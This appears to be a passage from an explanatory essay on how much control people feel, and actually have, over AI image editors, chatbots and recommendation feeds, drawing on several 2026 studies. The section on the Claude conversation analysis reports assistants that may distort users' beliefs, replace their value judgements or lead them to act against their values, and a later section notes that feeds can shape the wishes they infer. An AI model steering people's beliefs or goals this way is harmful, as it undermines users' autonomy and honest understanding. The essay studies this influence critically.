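### Free to reject, but less in control

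An experimental image editor called Atelier produced the opposite result. The user types a request, such as "make the leaves pop", and an AI model selects a few controls and sets their starting values. For the leaves, it might offer a contrast slider and a detail slider. The user can adjust or dismiss these suggestions, or use the ordinary editing tools instead.

Amin, Dutoit and colleagues (2026), in *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing*, asked 12 experienced editors to edit one photograph with AI suggestions and another without. Eleven preferred having the suggestions, but the average rating for feeling of control was lower with them (5.25 out of 7) than without them (5.83; p = 0.046). When asked to compare directly, six editors felt more in control without the suggestions, three felt more in control with them, and three felt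 no difference.

The editors made 26 manual adjustments a minute with the AI's suggestions, compared with 11 without them, and on average accepted only about a third of the suggestions unchanged. If felt control simply increased with the amount people did, it should have been higher with the suggestions.

Amin and colleagues suggest that the editors controlled how they adjusted each proposal but had less influence over how the AI formed it. The AI selected which aspects of the picture they could adjust, and they could not always see why. Several comments support this. One editor said that even a brief glimpse of the AI's idea primed them, and another admitted to getting "a little hooked" on its suggestions.

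But the editors may also have had slightly less actual control. Their ratings of how easy it was to undo or adjust an unwanted change fell from 6.00 to 5.17, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). One editor moved the sliders all the way up and still found the effect too weak, and another asked for a green boat but did not get one. The difference in felt control is also small and only just significant, and it comes from a study with 12 people and many ratings.

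### Being satisfied with a chatbot

People can also be pleased with software without feeling that they control it. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 chatbot users, about 70% of them students. Satisfaction averaged 4.22 out of 5 and felt control averaged 3.33. The average gap between each person's two scores was 0.72 times the standard deviation of those gaps (d = 0.72).

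The size of this gap is hard to interpret because the questions concern different things, and people might rate satisfaction higher than control for almost any product. The correlation between the two ratings is more informative. At r = 0.32, satisfaction accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in felt control, so measuring one is not a substitute for measuring the other.

In the same survey, people who were comfortable telling the chatbot it was wrong tended to feel somewhat more in control (r = 0.30), but those who double-checked its answers did not (r = 0.06). This may be because correcting a chatbot changes what it does next, while checking only helps the user decide whether to believe it. People who already feel in control may also be more willing to correct it. Pyae measured felt control with a single question and did not observe any conversations, so the survey can't show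 whether people felt more or less control than they had.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated analysis to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgements with the assistant's, or lead her to act against her values. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In one pattern, people repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest and apparently sent the assistant's words unchanged.

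To find out how people felt about such exchanges, the researchers analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down:

| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs up, compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential, for all three kinds | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Higher |
| Signs that the user had made value judgements that were not her own | Substantially lower |
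| Signs that the user had acted against her values | Substantially lower |

The low ratings partly reflect how the researchers identified these cases, since the signs they relied on often included regret. Some people who had sent messages written by the assistant later said things like "it wasn't me". The high ratings for false beliefs are more worrying, because someone who has accepted a false belief has no reason to complain about it. But each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated different answers.

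A thumbs up does not measure felt control. These users had plenty of actual control over the assistant, since they could reject its advice, rewrite its messages or stop using it. Sharma and colleagues ask whether people's beliefs and values are still their own when they make such choices. Someone can steer an assistant well towards a goal that she would not have chosen if she had understood the facts better.

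### What carries over from robots

As with other machines, people are likely to overrate their control over software that does what they wanted or expected, as good recommenders do all the time. Intervening is often easier than with a robot because people can safely undo an edit or skip a video, though a sent message is harder to take back.

It is often harder to tell what software is doing than what a robot is doing. A diner can watch a robot arm start to move and compare its movement with what she wants. Someone using a feed sees the video it shows her but not the ones it left out, so she can't easily tell whether her own behaviour affected the choice.

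The effects of a user's behaviour can also be delayed and obscured by chance. In a session of 20 videos, the reduction that Kaplan and colleagues found from skipping would mean about three cooking videos instead of about six. If each video is an independent draw, about one session in 11 would still contain six or more even then. The user would have to keep count over several sessions to be confident that skipping worked.

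People are poor judges of whether software has changed. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had people give feedback to systems whose accuracy stayed constant. When the task was sorting texts by topic, participants in every condition thought the system had become more accurate. When it was finding objects in pictures, they thought the system had become less accurate. The study measured perceived accuracy and trust, not felt control, but people who can't tell whether a system has changed can hardly know whether their feedback changed it.

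Researchers can measure actual control more easily in software than in robots. They can copy an account and give each copy different instructions, but they can't have a person repeat a robot-fed meal with the same appetite.

The largest difference is that software can shape the wishes it infers. A feeding robot may bring a bite at the wrong moment, but it has little effect on whether the diner is hungry. A feed full of cooking videos may make someone interested in cooking, and her longer viewing times will then seem to confirm that the software inferred her interest correctly. Software could follow every change in her goals even if it had given her those goals.

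People don't always lose out when they acquire a wish this way. One person editing an image asked for grass in the background, got a Swedish lake and was delighted with it. To find out how often an AI's suggestions replace people's own ideas, researchers could ask half the participants to write down what they want before they see any suggestions, and the rest only afterwards. If the second group's wishes were much closer to what the AI had proposed, the suggestions would have shaped what people wanted as well as the pictures they made.
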